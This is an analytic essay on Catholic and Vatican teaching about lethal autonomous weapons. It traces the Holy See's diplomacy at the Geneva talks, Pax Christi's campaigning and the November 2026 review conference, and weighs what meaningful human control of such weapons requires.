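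The dicasteries do not defend the claim that the step is small, and for a drone with one warhead it seems rather large. In paragraph 102 they rank the danger below a more immediate one, that people with malicious intentions will misuse the technology. Kowalczyk (2025), a Jesuit at the Gregorian University in Rome, agrees. In *Humans and AI*, he locates the actual threats in how people use AI and regards machines with goals of their own as science fiction "for now". In paragraph 103 the dicasteries ask for a clear stand against technology that inherently threatens life and dignity, and for the strictest ethical scrutiny of AI in armaments. This would allow some military AI, so the case for a ban depends mainly on moral agency.

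### A loitering munition under three kinds of control

Suppose an officer gives a loitering munition, the exploding drone described earlier, the profile of a type of tank and launches it to search a valley for up to two hours. The tanks have crews, so a strike will probably kill someone.

The argument from moral agency does not rule out a munition that sends back an image and waits for an operator to approve each strike. The operator sees the particular tank at that moment and may notice that its crew is trying to surrender. But the approval has to be genuine, and an operator who has four seconds for each image and approves nearly all of them is hardly deciding anything. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the common objections to AI that recommends targets. Paragraph 46 similarly warns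 against relying too much on AI for decisions.

If the operator instead has only a button to abort, the munition attacks unless someone stops it. If the operator looks away or the radio link fails, the crew dies by the machine's choice. The Vatican's premises rule this out in most cases, because doing nothing is not a judgement that these people may be killed. A possible exception is an operator who sees every target in good time and considers each one before letting the attack go ahead, which is close to approving it. The dicasteries do not discuss the case.

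If the munition has no operator, the argument excludes it. It may strike a tank an hour or more after launch, when the crew has surrendered or a bus has stopped alongside, whereas an artillery officer acts on what is known when the gun fires. Launching it therefore differs from shelling the valley, though a defender might say that in both cases an officer made the decision to destroy the tanks there. The two cases become more alike as the search gets shorter and the area smaller, but the note contains no limit on either.

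The argument does not apply to a missile-defence system that fires only at incoming rockets, like the ship's gun mentioned earlier, because a rocket is not alive. Sparrow likewise classes the Phalanx, a close-in defence gun, as automatic rather than autonomous. He calls a weapon autonomous only if some uncertainty remains about what it will attack even when it works perfectly. The exemption covers only systems that attack nothing but objects. A system that may also fire at aircraft has to tell a missile from an airliner, so the argument applies to it.

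The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) proposes a treaty that would accommodate this case. It would ban autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. For the tank, this could be more permissive than Francis's rule, because a munition designed to hit vehicles would probably be limited rather than banned, even though there are people inside them.

### Whether "human control" is too loose

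The munition also shows why the definition of control matters. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes speaking of human "command" instead of "control", because it is difficult to give people enough control without limiting the autonomy that makes the weapon useful. If command could end at launch, changing the term would not meet the Vatican's objection.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) offers a way to make control more testable by dividing it into five parts: how well the state using a system understands it, can predict it, can override it in real time, has time to intervene, and can audit its decisions afterwards. The illustrative weights for these parts are 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, respectively, but according to the paper, no published study supports weights for this particular set.

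With a weighted sum, a munition can score well even if its operator has no time to press the abort button. If each part is scored from 0 to 1, a munition that scores 0 on time to intervene and 1 on everything else still gets 0.90. To fit Francis's demand, the test would need a minimum score for each part.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that the minimum level of control should let someone take responsibility for the result, because control isn't meaningful otherwise. The official texts are less exact. Paragraph 100 repeats "proper human control" without defining it. Leo XIV's later phrase, "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), describes the person in charge more fully but sets no threshold. The criticism that the wording is loose is therefore fair, but it calls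 for a better rule rather than none.

### Francis's account of AI

In the part of his G7 text that he did not read aloud, Francis wrongly claimed that generative AI "does not develop new analyses or concepts" but repeats what it finds and gives it an appealing form. In 2026 AI systems made original mathematical discoveries, including proofs of conjectures that had been open for decades, which a program that only repeated existing ideas could not have found. He also described the mechanism loosely. A language model normally produces text from patterns it learned in training, rather than by searching a store of documents and assembling the pieces.

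The dicasteries did not repeat the claim seven months later in *Antiqua et Nova*. They acknowledge in paragraphs 3 and 8 that AI can find solutions its programmers did not foresee. In paragraphs 10 to 12 they instead distinguish human intelligence, a faculty of the whole person, from AI, which has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". They add in paragraphs 30 to 35 that AI has no body, personal history or authentic relationships, and that a person's worth does not depend on what he or she can do.

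The weapons argument therefore depends only on the premise that a machine is not a moral agent, not on Francis's claim about new concepts. A system can prove a theorem without having a conscience, and a soldier can be guilty of murder even if he could never follow the proof. Many autonomous weapons would in any case be much simpler than a language model.

The premise about moral agency is harder to test than the claim about creativity. In paragraph 32, the dicasteries write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which allows that a future machine might. But they rule this out in note 10, writing that even if a future artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, appeared truly intelligent, "it would still remain functional in nature". No machine's performance could therefore count as evidence against the premise. Someone who thinks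 moral judgement is itself a function that a machine might carry out will reject the premise, which the dicasteries support with a philosophical and theological account of human nature rather than evidence about machines.

Mark Graves, in AI and Faith's *Human, Artificial, and Emergent Intelligence* (2025), objects that the note treats AI as a mere tool, although AI is developing forms of agency and needs moral guidance. If he is right, the first premise could weaken over time, though he still wants people held responsible. Thomas Banchoff of Georgetown University, writing in Commonweal (2025), defends the sharp distinction between people and machines but thinks the note does not fully address AI's growing power to simulate human intelligence. This is a practical worry for weapons because an operator may defer to a system that seems to understand the battlefield. Kowalczyk distinguishes people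 from machines by intentionality, the mind's capacity to be directed towards something, but concedes that researchers still disagree about it.

Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, makes a more political criticism in *Antiqua et nova*, a 2025 commentary named after the note. He thinks the dicasteries separate people too sharply from the technologies through which they have always understood the world. He also faults them for ignoring the debate on global regulation, even in the section on war. That is slightly unfair, since they repeat the call for a prohibition in paragraph 100. But they propose no treaty, mention no negotiating forum and do not say how a state would show that its weapons were under proper control.

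## How Vatican diplomats and Catholic peace groups used the texts

For years, Holy See diplomats had been more specific than *Antiqua et Nova* about what governments should do. Well before Francis asked for a ban, they called for a binding agreement in Geneva and a moratorium until states concluded one. They later quoted him in support of both requests.

### The statements of August 2021

The Holy See made three statements in three days to the Group of Governmental Experts in August 2021, eleven months after Francis's address to the UN. The first, on 3 August, was about humanitarian law. According to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican* (2021), the delegation warned that "swarms of 'kamikaze' mini-drones" could endanger civilians in cities. It said that drones trained on limited data might misidentify targets because of hidden bias, and that the random behaviour of a swarm would add to the risk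 of indiscriminate harm.

The delegation also described how a self-learning weapon might break the law without malfunctioning. It could "deviate" into attacking noncombatants to maximise its efficiency, Catholic Review's *Vatican* (2021) reported. Better data and tighter limits might deal with that danger, but they would not resolve the delegation's other concern, that applying the law in a changing battle takes good faith and "prudential judgment", for which a person is irreplaceable.

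On 4 August the delegation asked for a "cautious and preventative approach" to avoid an "irreversible alteration of the nature of warfare". Francis had used similar wording at the UN the year before. The 5 August statement, on peace and stability, called urgent action against an arms race an "imperative duty".

### Who borrowed from whom

In at least two cases, Francis repeated what Vatican diplomats had already said. On 4 August 2021, the Vatican delegation argued that the "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making" was more than a complex collection of algorithms. Francis used nearly the same sentence in his World Day of Peace message more than two years later.

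Vatican diplomats had also used the words "adequate, meaningful and consistent" before Francis demanded such oversight in his message. Zengarini (2021), in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, quoted them from a speech to the convention's review conference in December 2021 by Monsignor John Putzer, then chargé d'affaires at the Holy See's Geneva mission. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, used them at the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2023, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023). Francis signed his message about ten weeks later.

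Putzer had also explained the adjectives, which Francis did not. Supervision is adequate if it preserves ethical principles and ensures compliance with humanitarian law. It is meaningful if concern for the human person guides research, development and use, even where no specific law applies. It is consistent if the weapon can never contradict the main purpose or result that a human authority has prescribed. An engineer could perhaps test for consistency, but a munition that chose which tanks to attack in a valley might pass, since its commander's purpose was to destroy tanks there.

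After Francis adopted the wording, Vatican diplomats could cite it as the pope's. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's permanent observer in Geneva, did so at the expert group's first session of 2024. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reported that he quoted Francis's "grave ethical concern" and urged the group to prioritize prohibition and regulation.

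At the next session, on 26 August 2024, Balestrero quoted the G7 demand in full, including the word "ultimately" (Balestrero 2024, *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*). In the same speech, he commented on the "rolling text" of possible treaty elements, a draft that the group's Dutch chair was revising from session to session. He welcomed its references to "appropriate control" and "human judgement" but wanted both terms to be clearer. To clarify them, he recalled Francis's distinction between the choices machines make and the decisions people make, and he asked states to keep human dignity at the centre of their work.

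Balestrero also saw a growing "conscience publique" in recent conferences on these weapons. The phrase recalls the Martens clause, a rule from 1899 that keeps people in war under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers them. Putzer had invoked the clause in 2021. Lawyers disagree about how much it can forbid by itself, but it gives diplomats a legal reason to show that the public finds a weapon repugnant. A pope's statement might help show this, although Balestrero did not say so.

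In February 2025 Gallagher used the phrase "grave ethical concern" at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate UN-linked body in Geneva, according to Vatican News' *Gallagher addresses 2025 session of Conference on Disarmament* (2025). Monsignor Daniel Pacho spoke there a year later, ten months after Francis's death, and still used Francis's wording when he warned of an "even more cold and detached approach to the immense tragedy of war". Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reported that Pacho wanted a moratorium "established immediately". A month before Pacho spoke, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the armed forces to build more AI and autonomy into their planning and tactics.

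### How a moratorium, a treaty and a ban fit together

In August 2024, Balestrero asked for a binding instrument and, "in the meantime", an immediate moratorium on the development and use of autonomous weapons. The binding instrument would be a new treaty or a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that legally obliges states to follow its rules. Such an instrument can ban the use of a weapon or set milder rules, such as limits on how long a weapon may search or over what area. A moratorium would pause development and use while states negotiate.

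The moratorium is in one respect wider than Francis's request, which was for governments to ban only the use of these weapons. The call for a moratorium also came before his request, and Putzer was already repeating it in December 2021, along with a proposal for an international organisation to share AI technology for peaceful purposes. In 2023 Gallagher asked for a pause long enough for states to negotiate an agreement.

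The case for a pause is that without one, states would keep building these weapons during the talks, and each new weapon would give its owner another reason to resist a treaty. But states have no agreed definition of the weapons a pause would cover. A moratorium under the convention would also need consensus, so the governments that oppose a treaty could block it too.

A government can pause weapons work on its own. Moscow and Washington each stopped nuclear tests in the early 1990s, several years before the 1996 test-ban treaty. The Holy See asked for similar restraint in October 2024, urging all states to refrain from developing autonomous weapons while they negotiated.

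In the same speech the Holy See backed the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026 against lethal autonomous weapons "that function without human control or oversight". The Holy See (2025) again supported a binding prohibition in a speech at the UN on 22 May 2025. On 25 September Gallagher asked the Security Council for both an immediate moratorium and a binding instrument, and on 24 October the Holy See wanted a binding prohibition "by next year".

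Balestrero had accepted that such a treaty would contain "prohibitions and restrictions", depending on whether a system was wholly or partly incompatible with the law. The Holy See's ban is therefore only partial, and would probably allow the missile-defence gun under restrictions.

Robert Latiff, a Catholic and retired US Air Force major general who teaches the ethics of technology at the University of Notre Dame, doubts that any treaty is worth having. He told Sadowski (2021), in *Push to ban ‘killer robots’ gets a boost from the Vatican*, that a treaty is only good if it can be verified, which would be almost impossible for AI inside a weapon. He thought existing law was sufficient, including Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons. He would have preferred the leading military powers to agree not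 to spread the technology.

Verification is a problem, especially for a moratorium on development, because inspectors would have little to examine besides software. But a treaty can still be useful without inspections. Armies have largely kept to the protocol on blinding lasers, even though it has no inspection system.

### Pax Christi before Francis's main texts

Pax Christi International, a Catholic peace movement that began in France in 1945, belongs to the Stop Killer Robots coalition. It is based in Brussels and has members in 60 countries. Its Dutch partner, PAX, helped found the coalition in 2013. PAX grew out of a merger between Pax Christi Netherlands and an interchurch peace council.

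The two organisations launched an interfaith declaration against fully autonomous weapons in Geneva on 13 November 2014, almost six years before Francis raised the subject at the UN. PAX (2014) counted more than 70 religious leaders, representatives and organisations among the first signatories. The signatories asked for "a comprehensive, pre-emptive ban" (World Council of Churches, *Religious leaders urge a ban on fully autonomous weapons*).

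By 12 May 2015, more than a hundred individuals had signed PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015). They included Archbishop Desmond Tutu, the Catholic patriarchs Fouad Twal of Jerusalem and Louis Sako of Iraq, and the heads of several Catholic religious orders. Seventeen national sections of Pax Christi also signed. Other signatories were Buddhist, Jewish and Muslim, and one was from the Moscow Patriarchate of the Russian Orthodox Church.

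Two more interfaith statements preceded Francis's message on AI and peace. In February 2021 Pax Christi Northern California joined the World Council of Churches and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement, in a plea against weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Ekklesia (2021) reported that they issued it for the International Day of Human Fraternity, which commemorates a declaration Francis signed with the Grand Imam of Al-Azhar in 2019. The groups warned against reducing a person to a set of numbers and against letting police and border guards, as well as armies, use such weapons.

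In May 2023 fifteen organisations, including Pax Christi International and its New Zealand section, issued the other statement, the World Council of Churches' *Statement of the Inter-faith Group of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2023). They had dropped the demand for a comprehensive ban and wanted to prohibit weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and to regulate those with limited autonomy. Tanks and missiles are more likely to be regulated rather than banned under this proposal than under the 2014 declaration, which makes it easier for armies to accept.

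Pax Christi's UN representative for disarmament, Jonathan Frerichs, told Sadowski in 2021 that many people agreed that humans should not outsource life-and-death decisions to a machine, and that "the Holy See has said it as well as anybody". Frerichs had promoted the interfaith declaration in 2015 while working for the World Council of Churches.

### What Pax Christi did with the texts

There is little published evidence of Pax Christi using Francis's words. Its representatives attended the expert talks in March and August 2024 and the convention's annual meeting that November, according to Pax Christi International's slide presentation *Nuclear Weapons & Killer Robots* (2025). The slides contain no papal text, although they date from eight months after the G7 speech and would have been an obvious place to quote it. They refer to the ICRC for the content of a new law and describe autonomous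 weapons as "out-sourcing the Sixth Commandment". Catholics usually number the commandment against killing as the fifth, so the presentation seems designed for a broader Christian audience.

PAX made its case in secular terms. Its employee Roos Boer spoke for Stop Killer Robots at the Geneva talks on 3 September 2025. PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* warned of "digital dehumanisation", cited Gaza and Ukraine, and asked for treaty negotiations.

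*Governing AI in Geneva*, Pax Christi International's report on two AI meetings in July 2026, cites Pope Leo rather than Francis. It mentions Leo's view that the direction of the technology is not fixed. The movement asks whether human judgement stays responsible for a decision or passes quietly to the system that prepares it, and applies this question to food aid as well as military targets. It also writes that what is missing is "not another framework" but coordination of existing ones. This comment is about AI governance as a whole, but opponents of a weapons treaty could quote it in support of their position.

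Pax Christi may have been silent about Francis because it lobbies in a coalition with members of many religions and none, and because the Holy See has its own seat at the talks and can quote the pope there. The movement mostly contributed organisational work. It collected signatures, attended the talks and helped to keep religious groups in the campaign.

### What Leo XIV kept and added

Leo XIV repeated Francis's central argument in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026. An encyclical carries more authority than the other kinds of papal text discussed here. Leo wrote in paragraph 198 that moral judgement involves "conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person", so people may not entrust lethal decisions to artificial systems. He also repeated the warnings that AI makes it easier to resort to force and reduces victims to data.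 The US bishops' conference (USCCB) quotes paragraph 198 in its background paper *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026).

Leo broadened the rule in two ways. His prohibition in paragraph 198 covers lethal "or otherwise irreversible" decisions, which could include an automated attack on a dam or a power grid. In paragraph 200 he rejects delegating lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". This might prohibit using a system whose reasoning nobody can follow to select targets, even if a person approves them and gives the order. Francis's closing sentence at the G7, about machines choosing to take a life, does not clearly cover this case.

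Human Rights Watch also quoted him as saying that responsibility must be "clearly defined at every stage", from those who design and develop a system to those who rely on it. A company that writes targeting software would therefore have its own duties, as would the army that buys it.

The encyclical seems less specific about the legal remedy than the Holy See's diplomats are. The bishops summarise Leo's third criterion in paragraph 200 as a shared global framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians and infrastructure. That could mean a treaty, but a government could also offer a voluntary code as such a framework.

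Campaigners welcomed the encyclical and added the call for a treaty that it lacked. The next day, Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, cited Leo's words alongside Francis's G7 rule and told undecided states to take the Vatican's position into account. In August the ICRC published a post by Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit in training and humanitarian worker, who wanted governments to take Leo's call to "disarm" AI literally and conclude a binding treaty. Writing from experience in the Global South, he argued that automated force would do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist it.

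The Holy See's Geneva mission took the encyclical to the UN's AI for Good summit on 8 July. Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *Holy See brings Magnifica Humanitas to the AI for Good Summit* (2026) describes a high-level conversation on the summit's main stage. However, the summit showcases civilian uses of AI, and the governments that could authorise treaty negotiations were to meet four months later.

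### The review conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown before the conference. In September 2025 Brazil read a statement on behalf of 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The conference opened on Monday 16 November and began badly when Russia blocked the agenda. Most states then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen supported a one-year deadline. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank. His account favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings, but it is detailed:

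- By Thursday evening the operative parts were in square brackets, the mark of disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
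- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the pair of terms Balestrero had used in 2024. Under the final mandate, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. The conference ended any realistic chance of a treaty by 2026, which the Holy See had supported.

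The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist, much as the G7 leaders had in 2024. Russia argued that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it wanted humanitarian concerns balanced against states' defence interests. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia is right that existing law applies to every weapon, but that law does not expressly require a person to decide on each attack, which is the rule Francis and the campaigners want. Most governments at the conference replied that the existing rules were not designed for automated targeting.

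Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk because armies were already using such technology. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement".

Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the convention. In 2021, Frerichs had pointed to a precedent, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which entered into force that year without any of the nuclear powers. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would not bind Russia or the United States either, but it could set a standard by which others judge them.

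### Whether the texts moved any state

Nothing in the public record demonstrates that papal texts influenced governments' positions in the weapons talks. The clearest evidence would be a government quoting a pope when it changed its position, but the delegates known to have quoted Francis in the talks represented the Holy See. Neither Jurist nor Løvold mentions a papal text in reporting the November arguments. Private influence remains possible, since governments do not always say what persuaded them.

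The dates also suggest that Francis agreed with supporters of binding rules more than he influenced them. Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument in 2018, two years before Francis spoke about autonomous weapons at the UN. In May 2023, Pax Christi International's *“Protect Us All” from this Threat to Humanity* counted 90 states in favour of binding rules, seven months before Francis's message on AI and peace and more than a year before his G7 address.

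Human Rights Watch counted 130 by May 2026. Some of the 40 or so newcomers may have listened to Francis, but they also saw the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and years of campaigning. (Stop Killer Robots' lower count at the November conference is not a sign of collapse, since 130 is more than the convention's whole membership and must include states outside it.)

The seven states that led the push for a binding protocol in November were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. All except New Zealand are historically Catholic, but the disarmament record of at least four of them explains their role better than the pope's influence does. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico also sponsored the 2016 UN resolution that opened negotiations on the nuclear ban, years before any of Francis's texts on autonomous weapons.
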